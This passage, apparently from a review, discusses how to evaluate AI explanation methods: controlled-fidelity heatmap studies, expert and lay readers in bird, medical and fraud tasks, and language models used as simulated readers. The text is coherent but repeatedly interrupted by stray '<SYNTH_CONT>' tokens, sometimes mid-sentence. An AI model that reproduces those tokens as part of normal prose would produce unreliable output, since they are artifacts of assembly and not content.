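Explanation methods differ in much more than fidelity. Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one and guided backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them. All participants saw the original photograph above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see at a glance which part of the object a coloured patch covered. This alone could explain Grad-CAM's small advantage.

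Kares and colleagues argue that the effect of the background may be small because people were equally satisfied with all three methods. But satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people perform, so the background could still affect performance.

*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) reports a similar effect of presentation. In experiments with 3,200 crowd workers, four methods and two datasets, the workers' evaluations differed from the automatic ones. Grad-CAM did best with the workers, although guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad trace the outlines of objects more accurately. The paper attributes this to workers seeing the map combined with the photograph, so that Grad-CAM could convey more information with fewer pixels.

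The maps also differ in complexity, which Colin and colleagues estimated from how well each map compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive. If the more faithful methods also produce more complex maps, they could help people less even though fidelity itself is beneficial. Baer and colleagues add that the methods in such comparisons often had similar fidelity scores, so any effect on people might have been too small to detect.

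Researchers can avoid these problems by making explanations wrong on purpose. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments that did this with bird pictures, architectural styles and logic puzzles. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse. But these experiments compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, whereas explanations from real methods vary in how correct they are. The experiments also measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, which depends on trust as well as understanding.

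### Heatmaps with a controlled error

Baer and colleagues made heatmaps that looked alike but differed in how accurately they marked what a classifier used. Their 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves of 200 time points. Each curve varied randomly, and the researchers added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide at a random position. The random variation also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly tell which one mattered without the heatmap.

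The classifier was simulated and always gave the class of the added peak or valley, so the researchers knew exactly which stretch a faithful heatmap should mark. For one group, the heatmap marked that stretch. For the other three, the researchers shifted the mark left or right by about 4.5, 9 or 13.5 points, so that it overlapped the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The colours, noise and smoothing were the same for everyone.

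Participants predicted the class of 20 practice curves and saw the classifier's answer after each. They then did the same for 20 test curves without seeing the answers. The heatmap was visible throughout. It showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley, so it couldn't reveal the answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true stretch | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
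|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Fidelity clearly mattered. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both differences were significant.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell at all, and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20. Neither test was significant. The estimated fall was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. A small error in the heatmap could therefore cause about three extra mistakes in 20, or none. This matters in practice because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between existing methods.

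When fidelity dropped from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% fidelity, below which further errors make no difference, but the results fit a steady decline to the level of guessing about as well. People at 70% were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so a further fall of 10 points would have put them clearly below chance.

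It is also unclear why people did worse with the shifted heatmaps. At 70% overlap, the heatmap still covered about 21 of the 30 important points, so someone who already knew the rule might often have been able to apply it. People may have failed mainly because they couldn't learn the rule from such heatmaps during practice. Few people named the rule, which supports this explanation. Researchers could test it by having people practise with accurate heatmaps and then testing them with shifted ones.

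### Who learned the rule?

People who saw fully accurate heatmaps averaged 69%, but most either did very well or stayed close to guessing. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which someone guessing would manage less than once in 100 attempts. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

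Baer and colleagues can't explain why so many people failed with accurate heatmaps. Six people in this group described only the heatmap when asked what the classifier used, so they may not have realised that they had to look at the curve beneath it. Others may have looked at the right part of the curve but compared the wrong property, such as the overall trend.

Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 named the peaks and valleys as the rule. Nine named something else and two reported no pattern. These 11 almost certainly didn't succeed by luck, so they must have learned something that worked. They may have learned to match the shape under the heatmap to a class without recognising a general rule, or they may have had trouble putting the rule into words. Interviews could separate these possibilities better than one written question.

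Knowing the rule didn't guarantee good predictions either. At 85% overlap, 17 people named it correctly, but only eight of them got at least 16 answers right. The shifted heatmap may have made the rule harder to apply, or the coders may have been too lenient. These findings come from exploratory analyses of small groups, so they are better treated as ideas for further studies than as established results.

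### When did ratings track accuracy?

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. At full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group predicted barely better than chance.

The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully accurate. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative in the cases where they matter most. Even with fully accurate heatmaps, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among people who predicted at least 16 curves correctly and close to zero among the rest.

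At the two lowest levels of overlap, ratings did not correlate with accuracy because most of the differences in people's scores were due to luck. Guessing alone would give scores on a 20-question test a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5. The 85% group is more informative because its members did differ in how well they predicted, yet most of their ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy. However, with only 51 people in the group, a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected.

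### What fidelity can and can't guarantee

This is the best evidence so far that fidelity affects understanding, but it covers only one simple case. The rule concerned one stretch of a curve, and the error was always a sideways shift. Real attributions can be wrong in other ways, such as by scattering importance over many irrelevant features. An overlap of 85% also doesn't correspond to any known deletion score, so researchers can't use these results to decide whether a particular method is faithful enough.

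The study also had no group without heatmaps. People in such a group would probably have performed close to chance, since the important stretch was hard to spot. If so, the accurate heatmaps helped considerably. But it isn't clear whether the heatmaps at 70% and 55% overlap were useless or drew people's attention away from evidence they might otherwise have noticed.

People can learn about a classifier from an explanation only if the explanation is faithful to it. They can sometimes learn from examples alone, as people without maps did with the leaves, but an unfaithful explanation adds nothing reliable and may mislead them. Sound functional metrics are therefore useful for rejecting explanations that clearly don't reflect the model, but much less useful for choosing between two methods with similar scores.

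Fidelity can't guarantee understanding, because the reader still has to work out the rule. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of an explanation that lists all of a classifier's parameters. Such a list would be perfectly faithful for both the toy lender and an image network. A loan officer could learn the lender's three coefficients in a minute, but nobody could use the network's millions of numbers.

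A faithful explanation can also answer a different question from the reader's. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers don't agree on what saliency maps are for, which makes the maps hard to evaluate. For example, someone looking at an image of a fox may want to know why the network chose "red fox" over "kit fox". An accurate map of everything that counted towards "red fox" might not tell them.

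Training a metric on human judgements doesn't solve this problem. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, 2026) presents an automatic score that predicts which explanations people prefer. It could replace some preference surveys, but preferences only show how plausible an explanation seems, and people may prefer one that teaches them nothing true about the model.

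Baer and colleagues' simulated classifier was also always right, so a heatmap that was faithful to the classifier also marked what determined the true class. A faithful heatmap of a faulty classifier can mark something irrelevant to the true class. For the husky classifier, it marks snow, which doesn't make an animal a wolf, and a reader might conclude that the heatmap is wrong when the fault is in the classifier. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the classifier and the fidelity of its explanations separately, which would show whether people can tell a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a bad model.

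## Do experts and lay people judge explanations differently?

A reader needs knowledge from outside the explanation to tell a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a bad model. For the husky classifier, knowing about animals is enough to see that something is wrong. Someone who also knows that classifiers often rely on backgrounds will probably suspect the classifier before suspecting the heatmap.

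### What readers already know

Studies often divide participants into experts and lay people, but a reader can be an expert in several different things:

- **The subject.** A loan officer knows that missed payments are a bad sign, so she would notice a lender that rewarded them. The same knowledge can lead her to reject SHAP's correct +3.
- **Machine learning.** A developer knows that a model can be accurate for bad reasons and may go looking for them. But people who are used to working with numbers may also read more into them than they contain.
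- **The explanation format.** Someone who knows SHAP's reference point can make sense of the +3, while someone used to relevance charts may misread it.

People who have one kind of knowledge may lack others. Kaur and colleagues surveyed people with machine learning experience, and about half showed no understanding of what the score axis on a SHAP plot meant.

Researchers have rarely compared groups of readers directly. Müller found only limited evidence on whether saliency maps help some people more than others, so some of the best comparisons come from studies of other kinds of explanation.

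### Quiz players with a computer teammate

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested people on Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the question appears word by word. Players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong interruption loses five.

The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 30 Mechanical Turk workers. Each played with a computer teammate, a linear model that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for similar text. The teammate could show its ten best guesses with scores, passages that supported its top guess, or highlights on the important words in the question. The study randomly chose which of these, if any, a player saw on each question.

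Highlights helped the enthusiasts most, and the supporting passages helped the novices most. The enthusiasts gained even more from seeing both together, but the novices didn't, perhaps because there was too much to read in the time available.

Without help, novices interrupted much later than enthusiasts. With help, novices interrupted at about the same point as enthusiasts but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas enthusiasts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

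The enthusiasts competed against each other while the novices played alone, so expertise wasn't the only difference between the groups. Players in the no-help condition also got nothing from the computer, so some of the gains came from the computer's ability to answer trivia questions rather than from the explanations.

Expertise didn't prevent every misreading either. One question was who wrote a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a passage saying that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This strongly supports the answer, but three enthusiasts rejected it, possibly because the "not" confused them.

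### Birds and explanations that don't fit

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) divided 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts using a test on six birds. Participants identified the species in 12 photographs, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The explanation was either a short description, such as a yellow belly and a grey head, or the three most similar training pictures, based on the network's features.

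The AI was right about six of the birds. For half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the explanation was "incorrect", which here means it didn't fit the species the AI had named, not that it had low fidelity. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three similar pictures showed Tennessee Warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect, although it could have led a reader to the right answer.

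| Birds identified correctly | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice, text group | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| After advice with text | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Before advice, pictures group | 45.8% | 8.3% |
| After advice with pictures | 55.4% | 43.0% |

Experts with the AI did better than either the experts or the AI alone. Non-experts improved far more with the AI, but they would have scored 50% by copying all its answers. Their accuracy was 48.8% with text explanations and 49.3% with pictures when the explanations were correct, compared with 42.9% and 36.7% when they were incorrect.

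The experts' success against the AI depends on the artificial mix of photographs. The AI was right about 86% of the photographs the researchers selected from, so it would be much harder to beat in normal use. Since everyone saw explanations, the study can't show whether the AI's answer alone would have helped as much.

Experts sometimes identified a bird correctly and then saw the AI give a wrong answer. In these cases, they kept their own answer 57% of the time when the three pictures didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species the AI had named. The pictures had no species labels, so recognising what they showed took some knowledge of birds. Even with that knowledge, the experts may have taken the consistent pictures as evidence for the AI's answer.

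With text, the difference was small and not significant. Non-experts don't provide a useful comparison because they had so few correct answers to stick to. They had identified only 46 of 636 birds before seeing any advice.

Wrong explanations may also do lasting harm to learners. Baer and colleagues describe a later study on architectural styles in which incorrect text explanations also made people worse at the task when they worked without the AI afterwards.

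### How AI training changes the reading

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggests giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as engineers and lay riders of self-driving cars, to see how their backgrounds affect how they interpret it. One such experiment compared 96 students from a university AI course with 53 crowd workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI.

Participants watched three simulated robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move without a reason, and one displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the values the robots' shared program had calculated for the possible moves. The program picked the move with the highest value, but the numbers didn't show why it was the highest.

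The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many assumed the numbers would help find faults, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. A few worked out how the robot used them.

People without AI training preferred the announcements to the numbers on every question except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

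Both groups overvalued the numbers, but for different reasons. Students and crowd workers differ in much more than AI training, and the experiment measured impressions of a robot, not understanding of a classifier. Still, it suggests a problem with testing a new kind of chart only on machine learning students, who may value it for what they expect to do with it later.

### Doctors and diagnostic AI

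Doctors are a good group for testing whether subject knowledge is enough to benefit from an explanation, because they know the images well but usually know little about how the model works.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* had clinicians diagnose skin lesions without AI, then with an AI's answers, and finally with answers and explanations. Among 109 clinicians, the AI's answers raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) from 66.2% to 72.3%, although 31 clinicians got worse. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain (p = 0.34).

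Clinicians' trust and confidence increased. That may make them more willing to use a good tool, but without better accuracy it could also make them more confident in their mistakes.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a benefit. In this study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while the researchers tracked their eyes. Explanations in terms specific to dermatology raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations, or less than half an extra correct diagnosis per doctor over 16 images. Dermatologists also looked longer at lesions when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

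The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment with saliency maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, first study | 66.2% | 72.3% | no significant further change |
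| Melanoma, follow-up | not reported | comparison group | 2.8 points higher |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The neurosurgeons' final gain of 0.8 points was not significant. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to both gains. Either way, the AI's answer accounts for most of the improvement, so comparing doctors with explained AI to doctors with no AI would greatly overstate the benefit of the explanations.

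All of these averages come from models that were useful overall. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that a biased model harmed clinicians' diagnoses and that image explanations did not undo the harm. Explanations would be most valuable here, since a clinician who saw that the model was relying on the wrong thing could ignore the model. But this only works if the explanation shows the bias in a way the clinician can recognise, and Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted faults suggest that it often doesn't.

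Accurate explanations can also mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, found that explanations helped when they and the AI were either both right or both wrong. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations led people to agree with it. For example, a text could accurately describe a shadow on a lung but accompany the wrong diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues' bird experts made the same kind of mistake.

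### Chest X-rays and trust that doctors don't notice

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Local explanations pointed to an area of the X-ray, while global ones used similar images from earlier examinations. The study included 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Each physician read eight cases with a simulated assistant that was about as accurate as experts in the field (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*).

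The type of explanation affected how well physicians diagnosed the cases. Both radiologists and other physicians trusted the AI more with local explanations, whether or not its advice was correct, but this difference in trust was only just significant (p = 0.048).

The type of explanation had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their diagnoses or on how useful they found the AI. Prinster and Mahmood infer that physicians can be unaware of an explanation's effect on them. If so, a hospital can't choose between two displays by asking its radiologists which one helps more.

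Who counts as an expert also matters. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiographers with students and found no significant difference in accuracy, although the radiographers did slightly better in every condition. The researchers grouped all radiographers together regardless of experience, and suggest that a newly qualified radiographer may perform much like a final-year student. Participants also used their own devices, which are worse than hospital screens for reading X-rays and may have hidden some of the radiographers' skill.

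Results from lay people may not carry over to doctors either. The systematic review also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw explanations from LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or a method that generates counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But a radiologist may see details in a heatmap that mean nothing to lay people, or notice that a generated image is anatomically wrong.

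### What expert checks in cancer imaging test

Most medical papers don't measure diagnoses. A 2026 review of 371 papers on explainable AI in cancer imaging found that 178 had not validated their explanations in any way. Most of the 371 explained the model after training, often with saliency maps or feature scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME.

Of the papers with some validation, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 combined several methods, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with medical knowledge. (These add up to 196, so a few papers presumably count twice.)

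The expert checks mostly tested plausibility, meaning whether an explanation made medical sense. A radiologist can confirm that a heatmap marks the tumour, but this doesn't show that the network used the tumour, because a map could outline it simply by tracing edges in the scan. It also doesn't show whether the map would help the radiologist with a difficult case. Only 45 of the 371 papers connected their model to a decision support system, and few tested it in clinical work.

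Disagreement is harder to interpret. If the radiologist objects that the heatmap marks a label in the corner of the image, the heatmap may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relies on the label. Someone with access to the model could test this by removing the label and checking whether the prediction changes. Without that test, counting the objection against the explanation could mean rejecting a heatmap that revealed a fault in the network.

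Expert checks still have some value because a radiologist can recognise that a marked region is medically irrelevant, which a fidelity score can't show. But the result is evidence of how well the heatmap matches medical knowledge, and papers should report it as such.

### What end users say they want

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) asked users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, what an explanation should tell them. The users discussed mock-ups of several kinds of explanation.

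Several participants were dissatisfied with heatmaps because the maps showed which parts of a photograph were important but not why. A birder already knows to look at the wing, so a red patch there doesn't help much. She may want to know what about the wing distinguishes this species from a similar one. Colin and colleagues criticized saliency maps for a similar reason.

Participants often suggested combining several kinds of explanation. They also asked why neither the app's identification features nor the mock-ups combined different sources of evidence, since human birders use appearance, sound and location together. The second point is partly about the classifier, because if a model uses only the photograph, an explanation that mentions the bird's song would be unfaithful, even if birders liked it.

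Morrison and colleagues asked their 136 participants when an explanation should sound certain ("definitely") or cautious ("might be"). Thirty-one wanted the tone to depend on how confident the AI was. Ten wanted it to depend on their own confidence or knowledge. Some of these preferred a firm tone when they were unsure, but one wanted it only when already confident.

In the experiment, tone had no significant effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately. The preference could still matter, because the researchers varied tone independently of the AI's confidence, so participants never saw the version many of them wanted, in which "definitely" would have reflected how confident the AI was.

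Interviews like these are good for finding out which questions people have, which developers often guess wrong. They are less useful for choosing a solution. Buçinca and colleagues found that people judging meals preferred the explanations that made them worse at rejecting wrong advice, and birders could make the same mistake.

### Interpretable to whom?

How interpretable a method is depends on who is using it and for what, though papers often treat interpretability as a property of the method alone. In the toy lender example, an applicant planning to apply again may want the gradient chart, a loan officer checking the calculation needs the relevance chart, and an auditor comparing the applicant with the average needs the SHAP chart. Each of them could reasonably find the other two charts unhelpful.

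Whether a person can use the right chart also depends on what they know. The claim that a method is interpretable is therefore incomplete without a specified user and task. For example, an experiment could test whether loan officers with an hour's training find more data errors with the relevance chart than without it. A positive result would not show whether applicants can use the chart.

An explanation's fidelity is the same whoever reads it, and a chart of random numbers wouldn't help anyone understand a lender's decisions, so interpretability isn't a matter of taste. Some methods may also work for many groups, but researchers have to test them on those groups to show this.

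In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022. They found that 150 of them (68.2%) made at least one claim about people or users in general, or otherwise wrote at least once as if their results held everywhere. The figure includes papers that were careful elsewhere, but a hospital or regulator may quote the careless sentence. Many ethical guidelines require AI to be explainable to the people it affects, and a study of computer science students can't show that a system meets this requirement for patients.

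## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Colin and colleagues recruited more than a thousand crowd workers to compare six attribution methods. Few developers can afford to run a study of that size, let alone repeat it each time they change an explanation. Doctors are also harder to recruit than crowd workers. Some researchers have therefore begun to give the tests to language models instead.

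A language model can rate explanations in place of people. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), for example, has 14 language models rate explanations of recommendations on six qualities, so that such ratings could be used while a system is still a prototype. But a model's ratings are no better than people's own ratings at showing whether people will understand an explanation. The more interesting idea is to have the language model take a forward simulation test, in which case researchers call it a simulator.

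### How the automated test works

The automated test copies the human one, with a language model in place of the person. The model is given a description of the task and some examples with the classifier's answers, then predicts the classifier's answers to new examples. Researchers run the test with and without explanations for the first set of examples and attribute the difference in accuracy to the explanations. The new examples never come with explanations, because these could reveal the classifier's answers.

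Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used this test on concept-based explanations of text classifiers, which list patterns that a classifier responds to. They produced the explanations in three steps:

1. They recorded the classifier's internal activations for many texts in a table $A$, with one row per text, and split it into two smaller tables, $A \approx UW$. Each row of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each text activates each concept.
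2. They labelled each concept with the words that activate it most.
3. They calculated how much each concept contributes to each class, using gradient × input, and showed the result as one of four symbols from "−−" to "++".

The classifiers sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. In each test, the simulator had 20 texts to learn from and 20 to predict, and the classifier had misclassified half of the 40. More than 23,000 tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, cost about $7.

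Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, one way of splitting the table, ranked first. Two other ways of splitting it ranked lower than showing no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 gave similar rankings on some of the same tests.

However, when GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its accuracy. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". They also acknowledged no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

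### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using four other simulators and six text datasets. They tested concepts, LIME attributions for words, and rationales (in this study, short justifications written by a separate language model). The table compares results for each type of explanation with results on the same test without explanations, using the real class names. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference.

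| Simulator | Concepts (three versions) | LIME | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | better in all three | better | no clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | better in two | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Phi-4 | better in all three | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | worse in two | worse | worse |

Where concepts helped, they generally added only one to three percentage points. The attribution methods scored almost the same. With Qwen-3.5-9B, LIME ranked first of ten methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, but it led the others by at most 0.4 points on average. None of the 45 comparisons between methods was significant, so a developer couldn't have used this test to choose between LIME and SHAP.

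Small gains could simply mean that the explanations contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues think it more likely that the simulators mainly relied on what they already knew about the task. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they saw only the task description and the class names, without any examples or explanations. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, a simulator's score is

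$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,b$$

where $a$ is its agreement with the classifier on texts the classifier got right, and $b$ is its agreement on texts the classifier got wrong. A simulator that labels every text correctly has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and scores 50%. To score 70%, it must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. These simulators had no information about the classifier, so they presumably made the same mistakes themselves, perhaps because the texts were ambiguous.

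On one set of film reviews, the simulators labelled nearly every review correctly, regardless of what else they had seen. As a result, they agreed with the classifier, whose labels they were supposed to predict, only about half the time.

The content of the explanations often mattered little. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" was made up of words like "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's main concept was about professors and scholarship, and counted against the class. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling them to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when they would disagree, generally lowered their scores.

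These results don't prove that the simulators made no use of the explanations, and the researchers don't claim that they do. The gains were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so explanations may matter more when a simulator can't easily work out the right label without them.

### Hiding the class names

Hiding the class names is meant to make simulators use the explanations. HIVE hid the names of bird species from people for the same reason. But an explanation can reveal the hidden names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless explanation that gave each class's real name as its only concept. It identified Class_0 as "surgeon", for example, but gave no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

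With the names visible, this explanation was no better than none. With the names hidden, it beat every real method. Its average score was 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with concepts from a sparse autoencoder, the best real method. (In one of the three versions of the test, the simulator without explanations had no examples either and could only guess, which makes the first gap larger.)

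The sparse autoencoder's concepts therefore added about 12 points, but they may have helped in the same way. "Teeth" and "dentistry" next to Class_0 identify the class almost as well as "dentist" does. Disguising the class names inside the explanations wouldn't fully prevent this leakage, because related words would still reveal the classes.

Poché and colleagues recommend always including such a useless explanation for comparison, and using several simulators and tasks that the simulators can't easily solve on their own. The simulators they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger language model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

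### SHAP-style attributions and a model's own reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also from 2026, tests explanations of language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so its results don't carry over directly to classifiers. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

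The attributions came from MExGen, which the paper describes as a version of SHAP for text generators. A fixed template turned them into statements, for example that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. The models also generated their own explanations, either briefly after answering or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers the judge predicted exactly.

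| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Rewriting the attributions in more fluent language produced much smaller gains than quoting the most important sentence, which suggests that explanations can sound better without being more useful, even to a language model.

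Llama's step-by-step reasoning added 18.2 points on average even when the judge had to predict the other models' answers, so about three quarters of its benefit wasn't specific to Llama. The reasoning probably helped the judge understand the passage. In one published example, it included the fact that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, which was the subject of the second question. The large gains from step-by-step reasoning therefore don't show that the judge learned how each model works.

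A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, also did best with Llama's step-by-step reasoning, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of GPT-5-mini. But both judges are language models, and the paper does not settle how closely such results match human understanding. People might not read a long chain of reasoning carefully enough to benefit from it.

### Training an agent for one use case

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier approach, which trains a new machine learning model instead of using a general language model. The model, called an agent, learns to answer the questions that people would face in a planned study. The researcher generates many examples, each containing the information a participant would see and the correct answer, then trains the agent on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the agent does better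 with one explanation than with another, the first contains more usable information for that task.

They applied this to three tasks: forward simulation, predicting whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting errors in training data like those in Kaur and colleagues' study.

If the second task used SHAP charts from many lenders whose applicants have the same averages, an agent could learn from thousands of charts with the right answers that a positive bar for a below-average value means a higher value would lower the score. It would then correctly read the +3 for the loan applicant's single missed payment. A loan officer could still misread the +3 as meaning that missed payments raise the score. A high score for the agent on the task would show that the chart contains the information, but not that people will find it.

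A low score from a language model is more useful than a high one, since people are unlikely to find information the explanation doesn't contain. But the model may also score low because it is badly suited to the task or lacks knowledge that an expert has.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues report that when agents did significantly better with one explanation than another, people did too. This is encouraging, but one of the human studies they used for comparison, by Hase and Bansal, had very uncertain results. Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend agents to help researchers choose what to test on people, and warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy.

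### Simulated and real participants compared

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared trained agents with professional fraud analysts. In an earlier study, the analysts had reviewed online purchases with a fraud score from a model. In some conditions they also saw the six features that mattered most to the score according to LIME or one of two other attribution methods. The agents were random forests that received the same information. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

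| Shown with the purchase | Agents | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the agents nor the analysts did significantly better with any explanation, which Martin and colleagues take as initial evidence in favour of using agents. This evidence is weak because the study had limited power to detect differences. The two groups' averages also differed. The agents lost less revenue with TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP than with the score alone, while the analysts lost more with every explanation.

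The agents also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud score did. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agents scored 0.68 to 0.73 and the fraud score 0.70 to 0.73. Similar overall results can therefore come from different individual decisions.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study with seven language models in place of the participants. The original study compared causal and counterfactual explanations in a familiar task (whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving) and an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe). Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted an app's decisions and rated their confidence.

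The two best language models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched all the results for predictions. The models did worst on confidence. If a model had a 50% chance of matching each result, it would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and these were the best of seven models. The chance of a random match was probably lower than 50%, because a match also depended on the direction of the difference. But Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the original study in their training data.

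ConSim cites this study as evidence that language models can approximate human results, but the study doesn't test ConSim's own explanations. Neither comparison had people and a language model predict the same classifier's outputs from the same LIME, SHAP or saliency explanations. The fraud study used LIME but trained random forests instead of using a language model, and the other comparison used written explanations.

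### What would agreement show?

If a future study finds that people and a language model rank several explanations in the same order, developers could reasonably use the model to choose which similar explanations to test on people. They would have less reason to trust its rankings for a new type of chart or a different group of readers, because the model and the people may have reached the same order for different reasons.

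One difference is that people respond to how an explanation looks. The length of a shaded word influenced how Schuff and colleagues' readers rated it, but a simulator that receives the importance values as text is given no shading. ConSim used symbols instead of numbers because the simulator performed best with them, but people might do better with another format.

Language models also differ from people in how effort limits them. A model may fail to use an explanation, as people do, but not because it is tired or in a hurry. It may therefore do well with a long explanation that most people would skip.

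Running one model many times can measure very precisely how that model responds, but not how its responses differ from people's. Using several models helps only partly, because they can share similar tendencies. In the 2026 study, three of the four simulators gave the same answer about 85% of the time.

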